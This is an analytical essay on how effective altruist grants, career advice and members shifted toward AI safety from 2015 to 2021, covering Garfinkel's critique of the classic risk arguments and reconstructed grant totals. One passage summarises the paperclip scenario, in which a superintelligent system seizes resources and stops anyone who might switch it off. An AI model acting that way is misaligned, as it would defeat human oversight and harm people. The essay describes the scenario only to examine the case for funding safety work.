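# How fast effective altruist money and careers moved toward AI safety, 2015 to 2021, and whether the written arguments came first

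## The movement, its institutions and the charge that commitment came first

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to find out how money and careers can do the most good, and then act on what they find. Its introductory page, *What are the best ways to help others?*, describes both a research project and a loose network of tens of thousands of people. They tend to start by asking how big a problem is compared with others, whether anyone can make real progress on it, and how. A problem that competes for money and work in this way is a "cause area". Examples include global poverty, animal suffering, pandemics and artificial intelligence, and members disagree about how to rank them.

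Between 2015 and 2021, a growing share of the movement's grants, career advice and people went to AI safety, meaning technical research and policy work to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI. Some members worried that the movement was committing resources faster than its arguments justified. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at the movement's 2018 London conference, Ben Garfinkel argued that the published case for AI safety was thin and that hardly anyone had checked it. Garfinkel himself worked on AI governance at Oxford and thought the cause was a good one.

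### Who steers the resources

Nobody runs effective altruism, and the introductory page says as much. Its resources are a good deal more concentrated than its membership, though.

Open Philanthropy was the largest grantmaker in the period. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had by then helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, and that its support for AI safety began in 2015.

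Coefficient Giving's staff compare causes on importance, neglectedness (how little money a problem already attracts) and tractability (how much more money would help). For lead poisoning, they can then track blood lead levels. For some other causes, Coefficient Giving concedes, the goal is so hard to measure that formal cost-effectiveness estimates help less, and staff rely more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison. Its example is the risk of bioterrorism, but the description fits AI at least as well. An outsider can check a grant of that kind only by reading the written argument for it, because there is no death rate or blood test to look at. The quality and date of that argument therefore matter a great deal here.

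Ben Todd and William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, in 2011. According to the EA Forum's entry on the organisation, it emphasised "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) in its early years, but turned towards direct work in research, advocacy and policy from around 2015. After that, its ranking of problems could affect where people worked as well as where they donated. 80,000 Hours says it has ranked the transition to powerful AI as the top problem since 2016.

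The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) dates from the same year. Its founders set it up as an umbrella for 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, a community of donors begun in Oxford in 2009, and coined the phrase "effective altruism" in the process, according to CEA's *About CEA*. Giving What We Can's *Centre for Effective Altruism* lists among CEA's activities the EA Global conferences, support for local groups, the online EA Forum and a grantmaking platform called EA Funds.

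The EA Survey is a recurring voluntary questionnaire for people who identify with the movement, run in 2015, every year from 2017 to 2020, and again in 2022 and 2024. Its questions cover, among other things, which causes respondents would put first and how involved they are, but the survey does not direct any money.

These bodies are not independent. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours. CEA had received over $34.7 million from Open Philanthropy by August 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Effective Altruism*. 80,000 Hours once reported, from a survey then unpublished, that it had become the biggest way people found out about and got involved in effective altruism. A change of mind at one grantmaker could plausibly affect career advice, and then the opinions of members who had come in through that advice, so a rise in all three indicators may reflect a single judgement.

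### What the funders feared

The case for AI catastrophe that most influenced the movement came from essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky and from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Garfinkel outlined these classic arguments in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). In his outline, researchers at some point build a system about as capable as a person. This soon leads to a system far more capable than any person or rival machine, because the original system can run on far more computing power or improve its own code. The more capable system pursues some goal, and most goals people might give it turn out to be subtly wrong when something so competent pursues them to the end. The stock illustration is a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible, which can make more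 by seizing resources and by stopping anyone who might switch it off. The story is meant to suggest that an indifferent goal and great ability could together be enough for disaster, not to forecast what will happen.

### The charge

In 2018 Garfinkel told his audience that about 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants went to AI risk, that individual donors gave it only a small portion of their money, and that most effective altruists surveyed did not rank it as the top cause. But 80,000 Hours and CEA were presenting AI careers as especially promising, and quite a few people were changing careers to work on AI or considering it, more than he saw for most other causes. He thought it was a good time to ask whether the original reasons for prioritizing AI still held.

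He began with a loose argument that he thought many people found appealing: the long-run future matters most, technology will transform it, AI will be among the most transformative technologies, and so one should work on AI. He accepted most of the premises but rejected the inference, because a technology can transform the world without giving anyone who works on it early a lasting influence over the result. For example, it is not obvious that an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well for people today could have done much about it.

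The argument requires a specific way in which events could go well or badly and then stay that way. Garfinkel considered three. AI might make war between great powers more likely, but hardly anyone had researched this. Early decisions about AI might become permanent, but there are few historical examples of lasting lock-in that people could have foreseen. Finally, an advanced system might cause an irrecoverable accident. Only the accident case had a substantial literature, the classic arguments, which were his main target.

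He said very little had been written: Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky's essays, and a handful of shorter pieces making similar points. Few sceptics had written a point-by-point critique. Most of the writing predated the rise of deep learning, the now-dominant approach of training large neural networks on data. In the later interview he recalled that the chapter of *Superintelligence* on giving machines goals spent only about two paragraphs on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

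He thought the age of the texts mattered because parts of the story no longer resembled the technology. In the classic scenario, a system becomes enormously capable and then receives its goal. Machine-learning researchers roughly reverse that order, choosing the feedback first and then using it to make the system capable. The scenario also relies on human preferences being hard to state exactly, but researchers had already trained systems to recognise faces and fly helicopters, which nobody can specify exactly either. He also did not see why one system should leap so far ahead of all the others. He concluded that the published arguments were "not decisive".

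After the transcript of Garfinkel's talk went up on the EA Forum in February 2019, a commenter disputed his reading of the classic texts. The commenter replied that the texts never meant that an AI would get its goal after its capabilities, and that the order hardly matters because a badly chosen goal is dangerous either way. The commenter may well be right, but this was the kind of exchange Garfinkel had been asking for, and it took place more than four years after Bostrom's book came out.

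A more sympathetic reply, *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, called the shortage of good critics Garfinkel's most important point. It suggested that the shortage arose because sceptics in machine learning, such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, found the arguments so plainly misguided that they saw no use in answering them in detail.

80,000 Hours released the interview in July 2020, but Garfinkel explained in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a question-and-answer thread on the Forum, that he had recorded it about a year earlier. His complaints about the literature therefore describe 2019. By then there were newer arguments, several of which did not depend on the sudden leap. He told Lempel and colleagues that he no longer much agreed with the arguments people had worked out at length, and that the ones he found more plausible amounted to a few recent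 blog posts. If the whole case depended on those posts, he would not feel comfortable advocating millions of dollars for the field or large numbers of career changes, and both seemed to be happening. Other versions of the case were in private Google documents or in people's heads, so members who had doubts could always suppose that someone had already addressed them.

One part of the charge needs softening, because detailed criticism of the arguments did exist. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the discussion forum LessWrong, objected in the Forum thread that people there had noticed many of the flaws well before Garfinkel did, and cited his own posts. Garfinkel answered that he had never meant to say otherwise. In the interview he had already credited the economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky at length in 2008, along with Katja Grace and Brian Tomasik. He could not explain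 why so few people seemed to have read the earlier criticism or been moved by it.

### What the charge leaves standing

None of this was an argument against working on AI safety. In the talk, Garfinkel called himself fairly optimistic about the field. He thought that no cause offered an assured way to improve the distant future, but that AI safety at least offered plausible ways, and that probably fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on it from a long-term point of view. By the time of the interview, he had cut his estimate of the chance of an existential accident roughly tenfold, but he still counted AI among the best areas to work in. He compared himself to a reader who finds a doubtful assumption and some missing steps in a mathematical proof. The reader should stop relying on the proof, but he has not learned that the theorem is false.

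Garfinkel also had Lempel and colleagues add a remark at the end of the recording. He estimated that *The Boss Baby*, a 2017 film, had cost more to make and market than anyone had ever spent on long-term AI safety and governance research, and he thought the field deserved at least five times the film's budget. He later became acting director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*.

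Garfinkel's reservation was about how hard the movement should push people toward AI safety. He was happy to see a machine-learning researcher with an interest in the long term enter the field, but uneasy about telling someone drawn to biology and pandemic risk to switch to AI, given the state of the arguments. The charge is that commitment came before scrutiny. One can accept it and still think the money was well spent, and Garfinkel allowed that the movement might have set roughly the right priorities even though its reasoning had gone wrong somewhere.

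*Superintelligence* appeared in 2014 and Open Philanthropy dates its AI funding to 2015, so the charge that commitment came first is false if taken literally. Two more careful versions remain plausible. The movement may have acted on the book before anyone had tested it properly, or people may, over time, have acted on reasons that were not in the book or any other public text. Garfinkel called one symptom of the second "justification drift", where interest in a cause stays constant while the reasons given for it change. He admitted to some drift himself, having entered the field worried about accidents and moved towards worrying about war.

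### Questions that records can answer

In the same Forum thread, a commenter suggested that instead of debating how well the community had reasoned, people should look at something more concrete: the views of the average member, the money given to AI, and the number of people who had moved their careers there. To test the charge, we should also look at what career advisers recommended and when, and at when the reasons for the shift to AI became public.

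Money is the easiest to date because grant records give a recipient, a sum and an award date. The award date should count as the date of commitment, even when the grantee receives the money over several years. But a grantmaker's database covers only its own grants, and Garfinkel treated individual donors separately. Shares can also be ambiguous. Garfinkel gave a figure of 5% for "grants" without saying whether he had counted dollars or awards.

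Publishing a ranking takes little effort, so an organisation can change its ranking years before anyone moves money or changes careers. The ranking is evidence of what the organisation was willing to tell people. 80,000 Hours says AI has ranked first since 2016, but that statement comes from a page it revised as recently as 2026. Testing the timing requires versions of the ranking from the period.

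People are harder to count than money. More than 3,000 people have told 80,000 Hours that they significantly changed their career plans because of it, but that total is self-reported and covers every cause over the organisation's whole history. Garfinkel warned that the figure of "fewer than a hundred" depended on how you count. Headcounts also lag behind commitments. Someone who decided on AI safety in 2016 and then did a doctorate might not appear in any count of working researchers until 2020 or later.

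Members' beliefs need a separate source of evidence because they can differ from funding priorities. A few grantmakers can redirect a large budget without persuading anyone else, and in 2018 most members surveyed still did not rank AI as their top cause, although the leading organisations were already promoting it. The EA Survey can show that gap over time, though its respondents are self-selected.

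The publication date of a document shows only that its author had the argument by then. So much circulated privately that grantmakers may have had good reasons well before anyone posted them. The date does show when outsiders could first read those reasons and object to them.

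## Open Philanthropy's AI grants, year by year

Open Philanthropy labels each grant in its public database with a "focus area", the problem the money is meant to address. To get annual totals for AI, an analyst adds up the grants labelled "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", counting the full amount of each grant in the calendar year it was awarded.

Good Ventures publishes a copy of the records in its *Grants Database*. One screen lists twenty grants from December 2019 and January 2020, for purposes ranging from salt iodization to prosecutorial accountability. Only three have the AI label. The University of California, Berkeley received $1,111,000 in December 2019. In January 2020, the research organisation Ought received $1,333,333, and Press Shop received $17,000 to support *Human Compatible*, a book on AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

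Grouping the grants by calendar year is partly arbitrary. Ought, a small organisation, had also received $1 million in November 2019, according to Longterm Wiki, a site that reproduces the grant records. Its two awards were about two months apart but fall in different years.

### The annual totals

Vasco Grilo's *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* (2022) applied this procedure to the database as of July 2022. Grilo found 107 AI grants, converted the amounts to 2020 dollars, and fitted a straight line to the annual totals for 2015 to 2021. The line rose by $9.34 million a year. The post shows the annual totals only as points on a graph, but its statistics are enough to estimate them.

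Grilo's forecasts imply that Open Philanthropy's AI grants from 2015 to 2021 totaled roughly $216 million in 2020 dollars. He extended a fitted line to 2025 and got $105 million after allowing for inflation of 1.75% a year, or about $96 million in 2020 dollars. The line rises by $9.34 million a year, so its value in 2018 is about $31 million. His forecast of $170 million for 2030 gives the same figure. A fitted line always passes through the average of the data, which here falls at 2018, the middle year, so the grants averaged about $31 million a year over the seven years.

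Known awards give figures for three of the years: $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, about $40 million in 2017, and $62.3 million across six awards in 2019. The 2017 figure comes from *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* by Holden Karnofsky, who was then running Open Philanthropy. That leaves about $110 million for 2016, 2018, 2020 and 2021. Dividing it so that the whole series has Grilo's slope and the same scatter around the line puts about $80 million in 2021 and about $30 million in the other three years combined.

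| Award year | Estimated AI total ($m, 2020 dollars) | Awards with known amounts | Their sum ($m, as awarded) | Largest of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.3 | 1 | 1.2 | Future of Life Institute, $1.2m |
| 2016 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, $0.5m |
| 2017 | 42 | 4 | 36.5 | OpenAI, $30m |
| 2018 | 8 | 2 | 1.4 | AI fellowships, $1.2m |
| 2019 | 63 | 6 | 62.3 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, $55m |
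| 2020 | 12 | 4 | 11.4 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, $7.7m |
| 2021 | 80 | 4 | 59 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, $39m |

The yearly totals are reconstructed estimates. The split between 2016, 2018 and 2020 could be wrong by several million dollars in any one year. The 2021 total is more reliable, since it would still be above $60 million even if the 2019 total were $12 million too low. As a check, a line fitted to the estimates rises by $9.3 million a year and fits about as well as Grilo's did.

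The columns on the right are a partial count, covering 22 awards worth about $172 million. They leave out the 2016 grant that launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI, because the later Good Ventures entry gives its date but not its size. OpenAI was certainly the largest recipient in 2017, since it received more than half of that year's total. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology was certainly the largest in 2019 and very probably again in 2021, when Open Philanthropy gave it about $8 million in January and about $39 million in August.

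Open Philanthropy's annual AI grant totals peaked in 2017, 2019 and 2021, and were much lower in the years between. A single grant accounts for nearly all of the 2017 peak, and another for nearly all of the 2019 peak.

### The grants behind the curve

Open Philanthropy's grant to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, was much smaller than the $10 million Elon Musk gave the institute in the same year. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of funders last updated in January 2025, reports the Musk figure.

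In August 2016 Open Philanthropy helped launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley. The date comes from a later record, Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*, which covers a further $200,000 over two years for graduate students and postdocs. CHAI also received help through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an outside organisation that hired machine-learning researchers to work with it. In 2021, according to McAleese, Open Philanthropy awarded CHAI $11 million over five years. The relationship was more or less continuous, although the award years alone would show bursts of support in 2016 and 2021.

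Open Philanthropy's growing commitment is easier to see in its grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 "despite strong reservations" about its research agenda. Staff were not convinced that MIRI's approach was more valuable than other research directions, and they found the technical quality of its work hard to judge. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy increased its support to $3.75 million over three years.

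That renewal was still running in February 2019, when Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years. Its view of the case for and against MIRI had changed little, and a committee for effective altruism support set the amount by pooling its members' judgments. A grant of $7,703,750 followed in 2020. The four awards grew from half a million dollars to more than fifteen times that in about four years, but counting grants by the year they were awarded distorts the timing of this growth. By that count, MIRI received just $150,000 in 2018, awarded in June for a programme to retrain people for AI safety work, although the 2017 grant also covered part of MIRI's spending that year.

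OpenAI received $30 million in 2017, when it was a nonprofit research laboratory. Karnofsky reported that another $6.5 million went to three grants for technical safety research, at MIRI, Berkeley AI Research and Percy Liang's Stanford laboratory. That leaves roughly $3.5 million for all other AI grants that year. A year earlier, he had expected each of Open Philanthropy's main causes to receive about as much in 2017 as in 2016. The forecast was far too low for AI because of the OpenAI grant. Without it, the 2017 total would have been about $10 million, close to the estimate for 2016.

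The largest award in the table, $55 million in 2019, went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy lists it under the AI label. The five other 2019 awards in the table total $7.3 million. The rise in "AI safety funding" that year therefore came overwhelmingly from one grant to a policy institute, and funding for technical research did not rise much.

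The fellowships were small by comparison but are better evidence of Open Philanthropy's long-term intentions, because each class committed money for five years to people who had barely begun their research careers. They paid for doctorates in machine learning, and Open Philanthropy chose fellows partly for their interest in the long-run effects of AI. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* records $2,325,000 over five years for eight researchers, picked from more than 175 applicants. Open Philanthropy lists $2.3 million for the 2020 class and $1 million for the 2021 class. The four classes from 2018 to 2021 together cost about an eighth as much as the 2019 CSET award.

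The other 2019 grants in the table were also long-term. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* describes a three-year award to Berkeley, made in December, that let the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt pay students to work on topics including robustness and value learning (getting a system to infer what people want).

### What a line through seven points can show

Grilo reported an R² of 0.42 for his line, meaning that a steady rise accounts for about 42% of the variation in the annual totals. The p-value was 0.114. He subtracted this from 1, rounded up, and concluded with "confidence of 90%" that the annual amount had grown.

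The subtraction is based on a misunderstanding of the p-value. Suppose that AI grantmaking had no underlying trend and the annual totals varied randomly around a constant level. Seven such totals would still show some slope by chance, and about 11% of the time it would be at least as steep as the one Grilo found, upward or downward. That 11% is the p-value. Working out the probability that there was no trend, given the data, also requires some view of how likely growth was to begin with.

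Grilo's method can mislead badly. He also fitted a line to the size of individual grants, which fell by about $0.26 million a year, with a p-value of 0.539 and an R² of 0.4%. He reported 50% confidence that grants had become smaller, though this result is no evidence of a trend. When there is no trend, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so his formula would give more than 50% confidence in a trend half of the time.

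For the annual totals, the mistake probably made him too cautious. Open Philanthropy was starting a new programme from nearly nothing, so growth was very likely before anyone looked at the numbers. The database also lists all the grants Open Philanthropy awarded, apart from omissions, rather than a sample of them, so concluding that $80 million is more than $1 million doesn't require a significance test.

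A test is more useful for judging whether the growth followed a steady path that could be projected forward, but seven points provide very little evidence of that. The estimated slope was $9.34 million a year, with a standard error of $4.88 million. With so few points, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.57 standard errors either side of the slope, from a fall of about $3 million a year to a rise of about $22 million a year.

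Even that interval assumes that each year's departure from the line is independent of the others and that all the departures come from one normal, or bell-shaped, distribution. Neither assumption is very plausible. A funder that has just given a centre several years of money has less reason to give it more the next year, so a low total is more likely after a high one. Grant sizes are also extremely uneven. Grilo tested them and could firmly reject a normal distribution, though not a lognormal one, in which a few values are far larger than the rest. McAleese found a median AI grant of about $257,000 and a mean of $1.67 million in Open Philanthropy's records through 2024. A single large grant can therefore determine whether a year's total looks high or low.

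The 2021 total affects the slope most. In a line fitted to seven consecutive years, a change in the 2021 total moves the slope three times as much as an equal change in the 2019 total. Dropping 2021 from the estimated totals in the table lowers the slope from $9.3 million a year to about $5 million.

Grilo's projection implies about $82 million for 2023, with his allowance for inflation, but McAleese put Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants for that year at about $46 million. The two may have defined AI safety a little differently, but only a large difference in definition would explain the gap.

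### Spreading the money over the years it paid for

Award dates show when Open Philanthropy decided to commit money, but they are a poor guide to how much the field had to spend in a given year, because all of a five-year grant is counted in its first year. Dividing each multi-year grant into equal annual instalments, starting in the year of the award, can correct for this.

Three large awards show the effect of spreading grants over their terms: OpenAI's from 2017, CSET's from 2019 and CHAI's from 2021. The CHAI grant ran for five years. This example assumes that OpenAI's $30 million covered three years and CSET's $55 million covered five. OpenAI then accounts for $10 million a year from 2017 to 2019, CSET for $11 million a year from 2019, and CHAI for $2.2 million in 2021. About $31 million falls after 2021. The last row below leaves out all OpenAI and CSET funding, including the roughly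 $47 million that CSET received in 2021. Amounts are in millions of dollars and ignore the small effect of inflation on individual awards.

| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grant in its award year | 1 | 10 | 42 | 8 | 63 | 12 | 80 |
| Three large awards spread out | 1 | 10 | 22 | 18 | 29 | 23 | 82 |
| The same, without OpenAI and CSET | 1 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 24 |

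Spreading the larger grants across years turns the first two spikes into a fairly gentle rise. A straight line then accounts for about 66% of the variation instead of 42%, so much of the scatter in Grilo's data came from the rule for dating grants. Spreading the smaller MIRI, Ought, Steinhardt and early fellowship awards as well would change any one year's total by about $3 million at most.

Without the two biggest recipients, Open Philanthropy's AI grants came to about $10 million a year from 2016 to 2020, with no clear growth. The figures for 2016 and 2018 are uncertain, but those for 2017 and 2020 support this estimate. Karnofsky's total for 2017, excluding OpenAI, is about $10 million, and the known awards for 2020 come to $11.4 million. This suggests that Open Philanthropy settled into a modest AI programme within about a year of starting, made very large grants to two organisations,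 and did not clearly expand its other AI grantmaking before 2021.

CSET again accounted for more than half of the 2021 peak. Without CSET, the 2021 total is $24 million, about twice the 2020 level. That increase is uncertain because the $24 million comes from subtracting the known CSET awards from an estimated total. The increase is probably also overstated. Most of the $24 million went to awards whose terms are not counted here, and the last row places the full amount of those awards in 2021. If many of them ran for several years, as Open Philanthropy's large grants often did, spreading them over their terms would move part of the money into 2022 and later.

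Analysts can get very different yearly totals from the same records depending on how they count the CSET award. McAleese cites an 80,000 Hours estimate, based on the Open Philanthropy database, that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. The CSET award alone was larger than that, so the estimate cannot have counted the whole award in 2019. Both treatments are valid. The first row of the table is the right one for comparing the date of a commitment with the date of an argument, while the version that spreads the award over several years is better for judging how many researchers the field could pay.

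Some grants also have no single obvious term over which to spread the money. Good Ventures describes a $705,000 grant to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative as lasting two years, but the award supported machine-learning researchers for one year and CHAI for two.

### Faults in the records

Grants appear in the database late. Karnofsky wrote that months often passed between recommending a grant and announcing it, though staff halved the average time from recommendation to payment during 2017. There was still a delay in August 2022, when *Historical EA funding data*, a spreadsheet of grants across the movement, found that Open Philanthropy had announced its grants only through about June. Its 2022 estimate scaled up the partial total using the share of grants that fell in the first half of earlier years. Grilo took his data in July 2022, so his total for 2021 may omit some awards from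 late that year and so be too low.

The delay in publishing grants also affects what outsiders could have known. A grant awarded in March might not have been public until summer, and a critic writing in between could not have taken it into account.

Entries can also change after publication. In November 2019, Open Philanthropy added money to MIRI's February 2019 grant and updated the amount under the original date. The annual total is unaffected because both months are in 2019, but the same practice could put money in the wrong year. The 2018 fellowship class may be another case. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* gives its cost as $1,245,000, while Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* gives $1,135,000. Both date the grant to May 2018. A later top-up would explain the difference, but neither record mentions one.

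The grants' focus-area labels are a bigger problem than their dates. By 2022, Open Philanthropy had placed some focus areas inside broader ones, so "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" was part of "Longtermism". The website showed both labels, but the downloadable file kept only one. Grilo found only three grants with the AI label in the file, and 107 when using the website's labels instead.

At least one reader made this mistake. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* calculated from the file that Open Philanthropy had given only $1.8 million to AI so far in 2022, all of it for one class of fellows. On that basis, the foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had given about ten times as much. The compiler replied that one AI grant from March 2022, worth over $13 million, carried both labels but appeared in the file only under "Longtermism". Good Ventures avoids the problem in its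 own copy, which lists the 2019 fellowship class under both "Global Catastrophic Risks" and "Potential Risks from Advanced AI".

The labels have also been renamed. Longterm Wiki's copies of the Berkeley and Ought grants carry the heading "Navigating Transformative AI", a name that was not in use when Grilo did his count. Anyone repeating his procedure today would have to match the old headings to the new ones.

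Finally, even a perfect filter would miss money that helped AI safety under another heading. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $4,795,803 to 80,000 Hours, filed under building capacity for work on global catastrophic risks, and $2,756,250 to the Centre for Effective Altruism, filed under "Other Areas". These grants total about $7.6 million, slightly more than all of that year's AI-labelled awards in the table apart from CSET. Only some of this money supported AI safety, and there is no principled way to say how much. But counting none of it is surely too low, since 80,000 Hours was by its own account already ranking AI first among the world's problems.

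The categories given to small grants can look haphazard. The $17,000 to support *Human Compatible* counts as AI, while Good Ventures lists $38,350 from the same month to support *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risks including AI, under effective giving and global catastrophic risks. These sums are trivial, but the same choice of category arises with scholarships and community organisations that receive far more.

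AI's rank among catastrophic risks seems fairly secure, and it depends less on these choices than the dollar totals do. NunoSempere (2022), in *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding*, sorted the database into broader categories with separate code and found that AI received more than any other catastrophic risk in most years, usually followed by biosecurity. The dollar totals are more likely to be too low than too high, because most of the filing errors leave AI money out.

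## Other donors, and AI's share of effective altruist giving

Open Philanthropy's records don't include other donors' giving, some of which came earlier. In January 2015 Elon Musk promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) for research on keeping AI beneficial (Galef 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*). FLI put it toward an $11 million grants competition. Nearly 300 teams applied, and FLI picked 37 to share about $7 million (Future of Life Institute, *$11M AI safety research program launched*). It kept the other $4 million for whichever areas looked most promising later.

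The $11 million in that title consists of Musk's gift and $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy, so adding FLI's programme to the grants in Open Philanthropy's database counts the $1,186,000 twice. FLI also defined the subject broadly. Its grants funded a study of AI's economic effects and a project on keeping AI-driven weapons under human control, as well as work at MIRI on aligning superintelligent systems with human values.

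### Individual donors and the smaller funds

MIRI depended on individual donors more than most. Its 2016 budget was $1.75 million, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), and Open Philanthropy's $500,000 grant that year would have covered less than a third of it. In 2017, when cryptocurrency prices rose sharply, several people who had got rich from cryptocurrency gave to MIRI, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. Larger gifts followed in 2021. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and $15.6 million from an anonymous donor. Together, these gifts exceeded the total of about $15 million that Open Philanthropy had awarded MIRI from 2016 to 2020.

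Jaan Tallinn, a founder of both Skype and FLI, has given largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which collects applications and has independent assessors recommend grants. SFF started in 2019 with about $2 million of Tallinn's money, passed on by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. SFF publishes every grant with a purpose but no cause area, so an analyst has to decide which ones are about AI, which isn't always easy. Its 2026 list includes longevity research, disaster food supply and an institute for family studies.

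The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the four EA Funds, makes much smaller grants than Open Philanthropy, often to one person. McAleese found that its median AI grant was $25,000, about a tenth of Open Philanthropy's. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) reported that the fund spent $1.4 million in all of 2020 and then $1,650,795 on 27 grants in a single round in spring 2021. Its managers expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million that year.

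McAleese's totals for AI safety run through 2024:

- Open Philanthropy: about $336 million, or 12% of everything it had given
- SFF: about $53 million
- FTX Future Fund: about $32 million, all between February and August 2022
- Long-Term Future Fund: about $10 million

The FTX figure may be too high, because the fund closed when the exchange went bankrupt in November 2022 and some grantees may never have received their money.

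Only part of this money was given before 2022. SFF gave about $30 million of its $53 million in 2023, so it gave at most $23 million in 2019–2021. Subtracting 2023 grants from the Long-Term Future Fund's total leaves less than $6 million. With Musk's $10 million and the two large MIRI gifts of 2021, donors other than Open Philanthropy gave no more than about $59 million, compared with roughly $216 million from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy therefore supplied nearly 80% of the money we can date from these sources. Many smaller donations to MIRI and others are missing, and including them would lower that share somewhat.

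In 2021 FLI received a gift of $665 million in cryptocurrency, which would overturn the comparison because it is three times as much as Open Philanthropy awarded for AI in seven years. McAleese left it off his chart of annual funding. I think that is the right choice for dating commitments, because FLI also works on other dangers and a donation to its general funds isn't committed to AI safety until FLI spends it there. A commenter on McAleese's post had the impression that FLI did not know how to spend the money and would give away far less than $30 million in 2024.

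### Money awarded and money spent

The 2017 estimate, which AI Impacts republished from the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog, adds up the budgets of organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. Its author tried to count money when the work happened rather than when a donor announced it. The total for 2014 was $1.75 million, nearly all of it at MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Spending reached $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had some programme in the area.

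The post's figure for 2017 was $10.5 million. McAleese cites the same post for a figure of about $9 million, perhaps because the higher figure includes a $1 million placeholder for the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation that had not published its budget. Both numbers are estimates rather than records of what the field spent, since the post dates from February 2017. Its author called the data for that year "a very loose guess".

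Open Philanthropy alone awarded about $40 million for AI in 2017, roughly four times the forecast for the whole field. Most of the gap comes from the OpenAI grant. The spending estimate included only the people at OpenAI who worked on safety, probably the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5 full-time researchers at the end of 2016. At the assumed cost of $300,000 each, that is less than half a million dollars.

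FLI's competition shows how much timing can matter even when everyone agrees on the scope. Musk pledged the money in January 2015. FLI chose the winners in July and planned to pay them over three years (Tegmark 2015, *And the winners are…*). Universities take months to process a grant, so the 2017 estimate assumes that the winners spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. The programme therefore counts as $10 million in 2015 by pledges, $7 million by awards and, on that assumption, zero by spending.

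The amount awarded in a year can also be lower than the amount spent. Open Philanthropy awarded only about $8 million for AI in 2018, less than the field had expected to spend in 2017, because researchers were still using earlier grants. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020, a range wide enough to include the totals from most of these ways of counting.

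Industry salaries also make spending estimates harder to interpret. Several researchers moved from nonprofits to DeepMind and OpenAI around 2016. According to the 2017 estimate, a researcher who did this could appear to cost about ten times as much without doing ten times the work. Some of the measured growth in 2016 came from these higher salaries.

### Todd's table for 2019

The most-quoted estimate of AI's share comes from Ben Todd's *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?*, which 80,000 Hours published in 2021. Todd made the estimates in early 2020 and described them as extremely rough.

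| Cause | Share of 2019 giving | $ million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | 44% | 185 |
| Farmed animals | 13% | 55 |
| Biosecurity | 10% | 41 |
| AI risk | 10% | 40 |
| Near-term US policy | 8% | 32 |
| Building the movement, rationality and comparing causes | 6% | 26 |
| Scientific research | 5% | 22 |
| Remaining catastrophic risks | 3% | 11 |
| Remaining near-term work | under 1% | 2 |
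| Remaining long-term work | under 1% | 1.8 |
| All causes | 100% | 416 |

About $260 million of the total came from Open Philanthropy. Todd averaged its grants over 2017 to 2019 because they are so uneven. He added $80 million that other donors gave to charities recommended by GiveWell, a figure he took from GiveWell's report.

The rest of the table is mostly guesswork. GiveWell thought its figures missed about $20 million, so he added that, plus $5 million for global health donations that nobody had tracked. He roughly tallied the medium-sized donors he knew of and put all other giving to long-term causes and movement-building at $30 million. For animal welfare, he used the ratio between the $9 million donated to the Animal Welfare Fund and the $11.6 million donated to the two EA Funds for long-term and movement-building work. Applied to his $30 million, that ratio gave $23 million. With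 $1 million for climate change and mental health, these items come to about $79 million, nearly a fifth of the table's total.

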